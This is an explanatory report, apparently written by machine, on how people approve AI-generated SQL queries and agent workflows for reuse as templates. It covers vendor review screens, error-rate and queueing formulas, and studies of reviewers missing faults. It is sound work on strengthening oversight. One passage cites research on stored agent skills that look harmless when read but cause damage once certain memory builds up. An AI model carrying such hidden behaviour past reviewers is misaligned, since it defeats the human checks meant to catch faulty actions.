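# Human approval of AI-generated queries and workflows before they are reused as templates

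## What it means to approve a query or workflow for reuse

Several software companies sell tools that let staff question a company database in ordinary language, using a language model to write the queries. Some of these tools let a person mark a query as correct. The tool then stores the query and uses it when someone asks a similar question. A stored query, often with blanks for values such as a date or a region, is a template. The same practice exists for workflows, the sequences of steps that an AI agent carries out with software tools. One approval then affects many later answers, and any mistake the reviewer misses recurs each time the template runs.

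### From a question to a query

A language model can write fluent SQL, the language used to query most business databases, and still get a business question wrong, because a list of tables and columns doesn't include a particular firm's definition of "revenue" or "active customer". *Cortex Analyst*, the documentation for the data company Snowflake's question-answering service, gives this as the reason for having a semantic model, which is a file or database object that defines business terms, measures and table relationships for the AI.

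When a user asks a question, the software selects the table descriptions, column names and example queries that look relevant and passes them to the language model with the question. The model writes SQL, the database runs it, and the user gets a table of results. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* describes roughly this process for Genie, a rival product. It also describes a mode for harder questions, in which the system drafts a research plan, runs several queries, adjusts the plan as results come in and writes a report. This series of steps is a workflow, and it can go wrong in many more places than a single query.

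One reason to keep approved results is that newly generated ones can vary. Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality* describes Genie as nondeterministic, meaning that the same question can produce different queries. Snowflake warns that different models produce different results, and its service selects the model automatically. Two managers who ask for the same figure could therefore get different numbers. Microsoft's *Prepare your data for AI*, which covers "verified answers" in the Power BI reporting tool, lists consistency as the first reason to store an approved answer and better accuracy as the second.

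Reusing approved queries can also save money and labour. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) puts some language-model methods at several dollars a query, and found that a small share of query patterns covers most of the generated questions it analysed. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) examined queries at a bank where a database administrator inspects every piece of generated SQL, and estimated that more than half of the queries would match a pattern already seen. Keeping approved queries as templates would let the bank reuse the results of those inspections.

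### An example: net revenue by region

Take an invented retailer whose managers ask every month, "What was net revenue in region X last month?" The language model writes this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS net_revenue
FROM orders
WHERE region = :region
  AND order_date >= :month_start
  AND order_date < DATEADD('month', 1, :month_start)
```

The two names that follow a colon are the blanks. Filling them in with "West" and 1 September 2026 and running the query produces one instance of the template.

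The query omits refunds, which this retailer stores in a separate table and subtracts from sales to get net revenue. If the West sold $1,000,000 of goods in September and refunded $60,000, the query returns $1,000,000 instead of $940,000. The error is easy to miss because the SQL runs, the region and dates are correct, the column heading reads "net_revenue" and the number looks plausible.

*MEM-SQL* (2026), a paper on reusing stored SQL, distinguishes a reworded question, which the same SQL answers unchanged, from a parametric change, which swaps the values but keeps the query's structure, including its tables, joins, columns and number of conditions. The missing refunds are a fault in the structure, so they will still be missing when the query is reused for another region or month.

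### Three acts that share the name "approval"

An analyst who adds the query above to the store approves it as a template, so her decision also applies when the query is reused for October, for the East region, or by managers who have not yet joined the firm. By contrast, a user who clicks "Allow" when an AI agent asks permission to delete a file approves a single action, and a manager who gives a thumbs-up to the September figure for the West accepts a single answer.

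Products often combine approving an answer with approving its query for reuse. In Dataherald's *Validate User Queries*, an employee asks a question through the chat program Slack and a data administrator reviews the generated SQL. When the administrator marks the query as verified and saves it, the software sends the employee the answer and also stores the query as a "golden query" for future use. Kyvos' *Verified Questions for Conversational Analytics* describes a similar button beneath an individual answer, which stores it as a trusted example. An administrator with a colleague waiting has more reason to check whether the answer is good enough to send than to consider how the query will behave months later. Databricks keeps the two decisions more separate. Its guide explains that when someone who configures Genie gives a thumbs-up, the software analyses the query and may suggest definitions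 to add.

Much of the evidence on how people respond to repeated requests for consent from software, including one experiment, concerns permission prompts. It is relevant to templates because the two situations look similar to the reviewer, who sees a stream of requests, most of them fine, and can dismiss each one by clicking a button. But the situations also differ, and the differences do not all lead to the same conclusion.

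A permission prompt covers one action with known values at a known moment. If the user wrongly allows it, the harm happens once, though it can be severe, as when a database is deleted. The faulty revenue template, run 40 times a month, produces 480 wrong answers in a year. A user can often tell whether she wants a file deleted, but to spot the missing refunds she has to know how the retailer defines revenue and where it keeps the data. Wrongly allowed actions also tend to be discovered sooner, since people notice missing files but may never notice a figure that is 6% too high. However, a permission prompt interrupts work, which makes a quick click more likely, while a proposed template can wait until someone has an hour to review it. Findings about prompts are therefore better evidence that attention can lapse than of how often it lapses in template review.

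For workflows, the third act carries more risk because running one can change things outside the database. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, calls a stored procedure "an executable commitment", as opposed to advice. The survey also cites work by Lan and Xiao on stored skills that can look harmless when read and do damage only once the agent has built up certain data in its memory, so a reviewer cannot rule out this problem by reading the skill.

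### The life of a template

A template starts as a query or workflow generated to answer an ordinary question. It usually contains details specific to that question, which a person or program has to replace with blanks. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) does this for workflows in a second step, by giving a language model the log of a finished task and prompting it to remove details such as the company name and fiscal year.

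Next, a user or the software proposes the query as a candidate for reuse. Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* describes a queue of candidates that the software draws partly from the questions people ask most. Nothing in the queue takes effect until a person selects Accept, Edit or Dismiss. The approval gate is this step, where a person must accept, edit or reject a candidate before the system can reuse it. Some systems have no approval gate. In *SkillCraft* (2026), researchers gave agents one tool for saving a script and another for rerunning it with different arguments, and let the agents decide when to use them.

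Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a review in which the reviewer types a question into a chat window, then inspects the generated query and its results. If the query works as expected, she selects "Save as verified query". Otherwise, she selects "Edit", changes and reruns the SQL until it returns the results she intended, and then saves it. Finally, she saves the semantic model and uploads the new file.

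An analyst following these steps runs the revenue query for the West, sees $1,000,000, thinks that sounds about right and saves the query. To find the fault, she would have to compare the figure with one from the finance department, or notice that the query is meant to calculate net revenue but leaves out refunds. The instructions include checking that the query works as expected, but this helps only to the extent that she knows precisely what to expect.

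If she had noticed, she would have made an amendment. An amendment is a reviewer's change to a candidate or template, or the correction attached to a rejection. It can fix only one query, or it can also change what the system generates or reuses later. The path by which it affects later output is called the amendment loop.

When a new question arrives, the software looks for a similar stored question, and products differ in what they do with a match. Microsoft's Copilot returns the stored answer instead of generating a new one. Snowflake uses the stored query to generate the SQL in its response. Databricks' Genie may use the stored query directly or learn from it, and in chat mode it labels a response a "verified answer" when the response uses the exact text of a query with blanks. Reuse can therefore range from running the approved text to imitating it, but the reviewer approved only the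 text.

The last stage is withdrawal, when someone edits or deletes the template. Someone first has to find a reason to do this, but the change itself is easy. Microsoft provides a trash can icon, and Snowflake's SQL commands can modify or remove a stored query.

### What the store keeps

Snowflake's name for a stored pair is a verified query: a question stored with SQL that someone has marked as answering it correctly. In its format, the revenue query would look like this after an analyst approved it for the West:

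```yaml
verified_queries:
  - name: "West net revenue"
    question: "What was net revenue in the West last month?"
    verified_at: 1790848800
    verified_by: Maria Keller
    sql: "
SELECT SUM(amount) AS net_revenue
FROM __orders
WHERE region = 'West'
  AND order_date >= DATE_TRUNC('month', DATEADD('month', -1, CURRENT_DATE))
  AND order_date < DATE_TRUNC('month', CURRENT_DATE)
"
```

The `verified_at` value is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, here the morning of 1 October 2026. The two underscores mark `orders` as the semantic model's name for the table, which may differ from its name in the underlying database. Another optional field makes the question a suggested starting point for new users.

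Unlike a template with marked blanks, Snowflake's format for stored queries has no field for values that change between uses. Its sample query, for last month's profit from California, has the state code written into the SQL. The query works out the date from the current day, but the region is fixed, so a manager in the East depends on the language model to put in the right region when it adapts the stored query.

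Both verification fields, the time and the contact, are optional. On 5 April, Snowflake (2026) announced a second way to store verified queries, through an SQL command, and the command's reference page, *CREATE SEMANTIC VIEW*, also marks both fields as optional. A query can therefore be listed as verified with no name or date attached. Neither format has a field for what the reviewer checked, which values she tried or when the approval should lapse. Snowflake instructs authors to make sure that the SQL answers the question, and warns that inaccurate entries can make the service less accurate. But from the "verified" label alone, a later reader can learn only that somebody put the query on the list.

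Other designs record more. *LLM and Agent-Driven Data Analysis* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes Datrics SQL as storing each successful result with the question, the SQL, the tables involved, the execution context and a verification status. The verification status matters because the system stores every successful result, and a result can count as successful without a person having checked it.

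A stored query can also affect more than the questions it matches. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* describes software that extracts definitions from verified queries and suggests adding them to the semantic model. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* describes using verified queries as the expected answers in accuracy tests. If the faulty revenue query were an expected answer, a correct query that subtracts refunds would look wrong.

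### Terms for judging a review

Three rates describe how well an approval gate works. The catch rate is the share of faulty candidates that reviewers reject or correct. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound candidates that they reject. The residual error rate, which is the one that directly affects users, is the share of approved templates that are faulty.

Suppose 100 candidates arrive and 20 are faulty. Reviewers reject 15 of the faulty ones, a catch rate of 75%, and 8 of the 80 sound ones, a false-rejection rate of 10%. They approve 77 templates, of which 5 are faulty, so the residual error rate is about 6.5%. In general, if *p* is the faulty share of candidates, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, and if reviewers reject faulty candidates without repairing them, then:

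residual error rate = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

A reviewer who accepts everything has *c* and *f* both at zero, and the residual error rate is 20%, the same as with no gate. A reviewer who rejects three-quarters of all candidates at random also ends up at 20%. The gate lowers the error rate only if reviewers reject faulty candidates more often than sound ones. The rate also weights every template equally, however often it is used, so one faulty template that answers the company's most popular question can do more damage than four other faulty templates combined.

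Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which candidates were faulty, which normally nobody knows. Evaluators can get around this by placing a known fault, called a seeded error, among real candidates and seeing whether reviewers find it.

The remaining terms describe ways that review fails. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. It can affect even the first candidate an analyst reviews, as when the analyst sees the heading "net_revenue" and assumes it is correct. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many approval requests, so it grows with the length of the queue. Snowflake (2026), in a post about its tool for improving semantic models, used the related phrase "decision fatigue" to describe what happens when a user has to make 50 separate decisions about 50 suggestions.

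Rubber-stamping is approving without a check that could have led to rejection, whatever the reason. The reviewer may be tired, too trusting, short of time or unable to read SQL. Some reviews that look diligent are also rubber-stamping. For example, an analyst might run the revenue query and see that it returns a number. If she would have accepted any number between half a million and two million, her check could not have exposed the missing refunds.

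## How candidates are chosen for review, and how much work they create

Finding the missing refunds takes time, and an analyst has less time for each query when more are waiting. In many products, the software largely determines how many are waiting because it chooses which queries to propose.

### Where candidates come from

One source of candidates is the record of queries a company has already run. Snowflake's *Mining Query History to Build Better Semantic Models for AI* (2026) describes software that searches the past 90 days of this record for queries that use only tables and columns in the semantic model. The software groups queries that differ only in their values, so revenue for the West and revenue for the East count as two runs of the same query. It then scores each group for signs of analysis, such as joins and totals. A query that just lists the first ten rows of a table scores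 low. Finally, the software picks a varied set of queries, and a language model writes a question to go with each one.

Snowflake's documentation says the software proposes a query for review only when similar queries appear often, the query contains "interesting semantic information", and no existing verified query looks similar. The reviewer sees up to ten proposed queries at a time and can refresh the page for more after accepting them all. The software also proposes up to ten queries for questions that users often ask and that match no verified query.

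A mined candidate can therefore combine SQL that a person wrote with a question that an AI wrote, and the two may not match. Suppose an analyst at the retailer wrote a query for gross sales, which rightly ignores refunds. If the language model pairs it with the question "What was net revenue by region?", the SQL and the question each look fine on their own, but the SQL doesn't answer the question. Snowflake tells reviewers to check that the two match.

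Selecting by frequency misses questions that are rare but where mistakes have serious consequences. A dashboard that refreshes every hour runs its query 2,160 times in 90 days, while the calculation behind an annual tax filing might run twice in March and drop out of the 90-day window by July. Frequency also measures demand, not correctness, since analysts copy each other's queries, including the mistakes.

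The rule about tables could do more damage in the retailer's case. If its semantic model covers orders but not refunds, the software discards the finance department's correct query, which reads both tables, and keeps the faulty one. The software also searches only the query history that the reviewer's role lets her see, so she may never see finance's version even without that rule.

Users can also propose candidates by asking for a review. Sun and Tomlinson, in *Building Confidence in Your Genie Space with Benchmarks and Ask for Review*, describe a button Databricks added to Genie that lets users request a second opinion and add a comment. An administrator then reads the original question, the SQL and the comment, marks the SQL as correct or changes it, and Genie notifies the user. This can bring in rare but important questions that selecting by frequency misses, because people tend to want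 a second opinion when a lot depends on the answer. But it only works if somebody doubts the answer, and the manager who sees $1,000,000 for the West has no reason to. The review also checks only whether one answer is correct, not whether Genie should reuse the query.

The third source is behaviour that the software treats as a sign of quality. Besides using the thumbs-up, Databricks Genie analyses a query when someone who configures the agent downloads its results. Genie may then suggest table joins or definitions of measures and filters, rather than whole queries. A download is weak evidence that the answer was right, because an analyst might download a figure to check it against another system. This source also leaves out correct answers that people read on the screen and use. A faulty definition can affect more answers than a faulty query. If Genie derived from the revenue query a definition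 of net revenue as the sum of order amounts, the error could affect any question that mentions net revenue.

### Triage before a person looks

Automatic checks can remove some candidates before they reach a person. The most basic check is to run the query, or at least confirm that it parses and that its columns exist, as Snowflake does. This catches misspelled columns and broken joins, but not the missing refunds.

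A stricter test is to generate several queries for the same question and compare their results, but the most common result can be wrong. In an example from *RubikSQL-HB* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a question called for a monthly average over a full year, and the system made five attempts. All five ran, but three divided the total of 104 by the six months that had data, and only two correctly divided it by twelve. Over 500 questions from a public benchmark, choosing the most common result gave the right answer 70.4% of the time, slightly worse than always taking the first attempt (71.2%). Models often repeat the same mistake, so agreement between attempts is poor evidence for approving a query.

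Checks aimed at particular known mistakes did better. On a separate set of 330 questions, Jia and colleagues added five such checks, including one for queries that count distinct items when the question doesn't ask for that. Correct answers rose from 257 to 270, and none of the checks made a correct answer wrong. Because they developed and selected the checks using those same questions, the gain on new questions may be smaller. The retailer could write a similar check to flag any query labelled "net revenue" that doesn't read the refunds table, but only after somebody has noticed the mistake.

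Duplicate checks prevent the most obvious wasted work, since nobody needs to approve the revenue query separately for each region. But if an analyst has already approved the faulty revenue query, Snowflake's novelty criterion could keep the correct version from ever being proposed, because the two look very similar.

The remaining option is to have a language model judge the candidates first. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop*, which tested an assistant that answered questions about a conference. Data experts wrote correct SQL for each question template, such as "What keynotes does [speaker] speak at?". The researchers filled in the blanks, ran the SQL to get the key facts, and used a language model to check whether the assistant's answer contained them. They counted answers that passed as correct, and a person reviewed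 the rest, which came to only 220 of 3,000 queries, or about 7%.

That saving doesn't carry over to an approval gate. Chen and colleagues compared a system's output with answers that experts had already supplied, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve a new query has no such answer. If she did, she could store the expert's SQL instead. People also saw only the mismatches, so any wrong answer that the model accepted would have gone unnoticed. A second test checked whether the assistant had correctly reworded vague follow-up questions such as "Tomorrow?". In that test, a model judged correctness itself and referred the cases it was unsure about to people, who had to review 276 of 1,500, or 18%.

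Snowflake uses a model to score its suggestions on whether the question is meaningful, whether the SQL is correct and whether it expresses the business intent well. Its data scientists reviewed the examples used to calibrate the scores, and the scores were meant to track whether human reviewers accept a suggestion. This works well if reviewers reject faulty suggestions, but if they miss some, the scoring may mostly remove faults they would have caught anyway. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 candidates are faulty and reviewers catch 15. If a model removes exactly those 15 beforehand, reviewers have less to read but still approve the same five faulty templates.

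It's also unclear how much a model should review. Jia and colleagues had one model choose or rewrite the SQL for each question and then tried three policies for a second model, which could revise the result:

| Policy for the second model | Correct answers out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 373 | 74.6% |
| Review everything | 372 | 74.4% |
| Review only outputs with warning signs, such as empty results or missing values | 376 | 75.2% |

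Both review policies drew on the same set of reviews, so the source of the difference can be traced. The second model gained three correct answers on balance on outputs with warning signs and lost four on the rest, plausibly because a reviewer looking for problems in sound queries will sometimes create them. But the differences are tiny and come from one run, and the paper treats gaps of a point or less as normal variation. Another analysis in the paper found that the selective policy repaired two answers and broke two. The result is a reason to test a triage rule before relying on it, but it gives little guidance on how human reviewers would do, since the reviewer was a model.

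### How quickly a queue builds up

Whatever gets through triage takes up somebody's working week. The share of her reviewing time that is spoken for is the utilisation:

utilisation = arrivals × minutes per review / minutes available

Suppose an analyst sets aside 600 minutes a week, a review takes 15 minutes on average, and 32 candidates arrive each week. Her utilisation is 32 × 15 / 600, or 80%, which leaves two hours to spare. Queues still form because candidates arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others.

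The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, candidates that arrive at random and review times that vary widely (in mathematical terms, they follow an exponential distribution). Call the average review time *S*, the utilisation *u* and the average time a candidate spends in the system *W*, including its own review. If a new candidate finds on average *N* others ahead of it, counting the one under review, then *W* = *S*(*N* + 1). In the long run, *N* also equals the arrival rate multiplied by *W*, and the arrival rate multiplied by *S* is the utilisation. Putting these together gives *W* = *S* + *uW*, and so:

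time in the system = review time / (1 − utilisation)

At 80% utilisation, or 32 candidates a week, a candidate is in the system for 75 minutes, five times the review time. Only six more candidates a week raise utilisation to 95% and quadruple that time to 300 minutes, twenty times the review time. These are minutes of reviewing time, so if the analyst reviews for two hours a day, 300 minutes is two and a half working days. At 40 candidates a week she has no slack, and the backlog keeps growing.

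Dismissing one of Snowflake's suggestions removes it only for the current session, and it may return when the reviewer refreshes the page. If the analyst dismisses eight of her 32 candidates, and each comes back once and takes as long to review as the first time, she has 40 reviews to do. Suggestions that arrive ten at a time also wait longer than the formula predicts, because it applies to suggestions that arrive separately.

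It makes sense to handle reviews that users have requested before queries mined from the history, because a user may be delaying a presentation until the review is done. Mined queries can wait weeks for a quieter day, since the system will keep generating answers to those questions as it did before.

### How long a review is worth

The 15 minutes in that example was an assumption, and the right figure depends mostly on how often the template will run. A longer review finds more faults but uses more of the analyst's time, and each extra minute finds less than the one before. A simple way to model this is:

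catch rate after *t* minutes = 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

*T* is the average time a reviewer takes to find a fault when there is one. If *T* is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of faults within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the same formula to people checking AI drafts and traces it to Koopman's 1946 work on search theory.

Suppose that a template will run *n* times, that each wrong answer costs *L*, that a share *e* of candidates is faulty, and that a minute of the reviewer's time costs *w*. The expected cost of a review lasting *t* minutes, together with the faults it misses, is:

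*wt* + *nLe* exp(−*t*/*T*)

The reviewer should stop when another minute costs as much as it saves, which happens when *w* = (*nLe*/*T*) exp(−*t*/*T*). Solving for *t* gives:

best *t* = *T* ln(*nLe*/(*wT*))

If *nLe* is no greater than *wT*, the best review time is zero. The table assumes that *T* is 5 minutes, a wrong answer costs $20, 10% of candidates are faulty and a minute of review costs $1.

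| Times the template will run | Best review time | Faults caught | Expected cost with no review | Expected cost with the best review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | $2 | $2 |
| 37 | 13.5 minutes | 93% | $74 | $18.50 |
| 370 | 25 minutes | 99% | $740 | $30 |

The SQL could be identical in all three rows. A glance may be enough to approve a single answer, but far too little if the same click also stores the query for a year.

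A tenfold increase in either use or the cost of a wrong answer adds about 11.5 minutes to the justified review time, but the frequency criterion only counts use. Under the same assumptions, a question that comes up four times a year and costs $5,000 to get wrong justifies 30 minutes of review, more than the template that runs 370 times. It would be better to order the queue by the number of uses multiplied by the cost of a wrong answer and the chance of a fault, though a company would have to estimate the last two.

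Lijo concludes from this kind of model that if reviewers adjust their effort correctly, a better AI shortens the reviews without making the approved work more accurate. In the template version, the share of candidates that are faulty and get through is *wT*/(*nL*), which doesn't depend on *e*. For the template that runs 37 times, this share is about 0.7%, whether 10% or 5% of candidates start out faulty. Accuracy improves only when the AI becomes so reliable that review is no longer worthwhile, or when something makes faults quicker to find.

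Reviewers don't know the true error rate, and Lijo shows that underestimating it is much worse than overestimating it. For the template that runs 370 times, a reviewer who believes that 1% of candidates are faulty, when the true rate is 10%, stops after 13.5 minutes, and the expected cost rises from $30 to about $63. A reviewer who believes that every candidate is faulty spends 36.5 minutes, and the expected cost rises only to $37.

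Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate one-tenth of the true rate, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, and in none when the instructions were accurate. The formula predicts a gradual change in checking, but the reviewer tended to switch between checking nearly everything and checking very little. The experiment involved no human reviewers, so the formula is better used for comparing candidates than for setting a timer.

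The formula's most doubtful assumption is that enough time will reveal any fault. An analyst who doesn't know that the retailer keeps refunds in a separate table may never find the error, however long she looks at the SQL. If 40% of faults are invisible to her, no review she does can reduce the $740 expected loss below $296, and the money would be better spent on a review by someone from finance. The formula also assumes steady attention, which becomes less realistic as the session goes on.

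Reviewing ten suggestions at 25 minutes each takes over four hours, and reviewing the 50 that Snowflake associated with decision fatigue would take more than 11 hours even at 13.5 minutes each. Under the formula, reviewers who are short of time would raise *w* to reflect what a minute could achieve elsewhere in the queue. Doubling *w* cuts about 3.5 minutes from each review and drops the least valuable candidates. So it's better to leave some candidates unapproved than to review all of them hastily.

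### What happened when AI multiplied the code to review

Published measurements of how many templates companies review are lacking, but there is good evidence from a similar process in software development. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes take effect. As with a template, one approval lets the code run many times.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

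The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but the company coped mainly by shifting review to automated tools. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. These figures don't measure rubber-stamping, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without comment.

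The delays also fit the queue arithmetic. He and colleagues found that, before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That minimum peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

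The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is some evidence that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss faults nobody has noticed or undone, and a wrong revenue figure is easier to overlook than a crashing program. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its review figures show a trend without establishing the cause.

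In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some people see human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting from AI, while others think a person must stay involved at every step.

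Many published workflows have no human approval step. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public workflows that use language models on n8n, a platform for connecting software services. The study traced whether a model's output could lead to an outside action, such as sending an email, and whether a person had to approve it first. It found a human approval step in 167 workflows, or 2.78%.

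That figure is a share of all 6,003 workflows, including 1,363 in which the researchers found no path from the model to an outside action and 372 in which they couldn't trace the model's part at all. Among the 4,268 workflows that did have such a path, about 3.9% had an approval step. A workflow counted as human-approved if just one of its paths had an approval step, which raises the percentage. But the method looked for explicit approval steps, so it could miss a workflow that saves an email as a draft for a person to send. Public workflows are also often demonstrations, and companies may add approval steps before using them.

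The figure also measures approval of individual actions while a workflow runs, not how carefully anyone reviewed the workflow before switching it on. When there is no later approval step, that first review is a person's only chance to stop a bad action, so by the reasoning above it deserves more time.

Some of the workflows that involve a person limit how often they request review. Tang and colleagues describe one that reads invoices, checks for duplicates, compares the details with a database and sends only ambiguous cases to a reviewer. Its checks don't fully compare the extracted details with the original invoice, so a misread but plausible amount could still pass without review. Another workflow requests approval before publishing AI-written content, and unanswered requests go to a manager.

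## What the reviewer sees, and whether faults can be found

Extra time helps a reviewer only if the fault is visible in what she sees. Most review screens show her a single instance: a question, some SQL and the result for particular values. But her approval covers every later run, including those with values she has never tried.

### One instance, many later uses

Take the retailer's revenue query, run for the West in September. An analyst could check it in three ways.

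She could check the SQL against the question phrase by phrase. The condition on `region` covers "region X", and the two date conditions cover "last month". The column that the language model named `net_revenue` seems to cover "net revenue", but it only adds up order amounts. With this check, she would notice the missing refunds only if she knew that the retailer keeps them in another table.

The reviewer could check whether the result is plausible, but $1,000,000 and the correct figure of $940,000 are both plausible, so she would still need to compare the result with the finance department's figure.

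She could also try other regions and dates, but if customers return about 6% of goods everywhere, every result will be too high by a similar proportion and none will stand out. An unusual month would be more useful. Suppose that after a product recall the West refunded $250,000 in a month when it sold only $200,000 of goods. Net revenue was −$50,000, but the query returns $200,000, which should look wrong to anyone who remembers the recall.

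Trying other values is much better at finding faults that don't show up in the first instance. Suppose the model had written the region condition as `region LIKE :region || '%'`, which matches every region whose name begins with the given word. The query works for the West. But if the retailer has both a North and a Northeast, a query for the North adds the two together. A correct answer for the West is therefore not enough reason for an analyst to approve the template. Snowflake's review instructions don't mention trying other values.

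### Snowflake's three review designs

In its February 2026 post about improving semantic models, Snowflake describes two review screens it built and a third it plans. The suggestions under review are mostly new descriptions, synonyms, filters and measures, not whole queries, but accepting one also affects many later answers.

Snowflake's first version analysed up to 50 verified queries, which took one to two hours, and then showed every proposed change in one large diff, a before-and-after comparison of the whole semantic model with the new text highlighted. It also showed accuracy scores from before and after, the number of changes of each kind, and the verified queries that had improved. Early users wouldn't accept the changes as a whole, even when the scores had clearly risen, because they didn't fully understand what they would be changing in a live system. They wanted to review the suggestions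 individually and edit some of them. But in interviews they were happy with most of the suggestions, so Snowflake concluded that the problem was the interface.

The users also had good reason to be cautious about the scores, because the software calculates them by comparing newly generated SQL with the verified queries, any of which could be faulty.

Snowflake then put each change on a separate card, which the user could accept or reject. This gave users more control, but they had to review 50 suggestions one at a time and couldn't easily tell which changes the system needed to answer correctly. Checking a card often meant leaving the editor. To judge whether a proposed filter matched the company's definition of "active users", for example, an analyst had to run SQL in a worksheet or find a dashboard. Before seeing any suggestions, users also had to choose computing resources, set up permissions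 and assemble a list of verified queries.

In the planned design, an AI agent would do that work. A user might type that the sales team keeps asking about "qualified pipeline" and that the system doesn't understand the term. The agent would search documents, Slack conversations and existing dashboards to find how the company calculates it, then propose a definition and check the resulting SQL. The analyst would then accept or edit the suggestion, which would come with evidence.

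This is a vendor's account of its own product, without controlled data. Snowflake gives no catch rates for any of the designs, and a suggestion that users often accept can still be wrong. The account is more useful for showing that much of the information a reviewer needs is outside the editor. In the retailer's case, an agent that found the finance department's dashboard could put $940,000 next to $1,000,000, giving the analyst an obvious reason to look further. But if the agent found a dashboard built on the same faulty query, the two figures would match, and the analyst would be more confident than if she had seen no evidence.

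### How often people find faults

Even people who know that a query is wrong often fail to fix it. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave 26 people incorrect AI-generated queries to repair. Nine participants were new to SQL or barely knew it, ten knew the basics and seven were experienced. They spent about two minutes on each query and repaired 56% correctly. The success rate was 73% for easy queries and 30% for hard ones.

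This isn't a catch rate, because every query was faulty and nobody had to decide whether a query was sound. Ning and colleagues did conclude that people dealt better with faults confined to one part of the query, such as a wrong value in a condition, than with faults involving several tables, although the size of the difference varies between their analyses. The missing refunds involve a table that the query doesn't even mention.

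Reviewers can still miss faults when they have better AI assistance. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, asked 16 people to fix four deliberately difficult queries, with up to 20 minutes for each. Participants could use ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 on three of the four. They considered 37 of 59 attempts finished, but 13 of those 37 queries (about a third) were still wrong, even though participants knew that each query had started with a bug and they had been given written requirements.

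Participants typically spent 5.5 minutes working out what the task and the query meant, and only 1.3 minutes verifying a solution. Most traced the SQL clause by clause and ran it to see whether the output looked right. Only five ran partial versions of their solution to look at intermediate results, and three checked individual rows against the requirements. Two said they would have built a small test database if they'd had more time.

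On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 working alone fixed between 90% and 100% of the queries, but the researchers' instructions spelled out what each query was supposed to do. A model that is good at checking SQL against a rule can still be no help as a reviewer if nobody has given it the rule. The retailer's model, for example, can't check that net revenue excludes refunds unless somebody has written that down. Participants often left out this kind of information too. Of 60 prompts that involved SQL, 33 contained neither the task requirements nor a description of the tables.

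Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary approval, because participants didn't know in advance whether the SQL was wrong. They gave 12 questions each to 20 people who knew SQL. Half used a tool based on GPT-4o, which is now well behind the leading models, and could edit the SQL it generated. The other half wrote their own. The AI group was 31% faster per question but got only 46% of answers right, against 64% for the other group. With so few participants, the accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it narrows to 50% against 64% without one participant whose system kept timing out.

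Of the AI group's 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. One question was how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people in the group submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail, Ansel and Douglas Adams. It returned 39, which looks plausible, but the correct answer was 21. Haste doesn't seem to explain the errors, since people spent longer on the questions they got wrong. Their positive remarks while working didn't reliably indicate a correct answer either, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a template is sound.

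The experiment doesn't give a catch rate either. The software didn't record the model's first version of each query, so there's no way to separate the faults that people missed from those they introduced or corrected.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, studied acceptance more directly by asking 22 professionals at a large software company to judge whether AI-generated analyses were correct. The participants used the AI's explanation, its Python code, and tables of the original and intermediate data. They carried out 52 reviews, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error, and noticed a possible problem in 34. In at least five reviews of a faulty analysis, then, the reviewer noticed nothing wrong. The true number could be higher, because some of the problems they noticed may not have been real. The reviewers had just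 completed a practice task containing an error, which the researchers included to make them more alert.

In 41 of the 52 reviews, people started by following what the AI had done. They usually turned to the data after something had made them suspicious. This order is a disadvantage for the revenue query, because each step in the SQL is reasonable and the sign of trouble is in the refunds table, which a reviewer has no reason to open.

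### What different displays reveal

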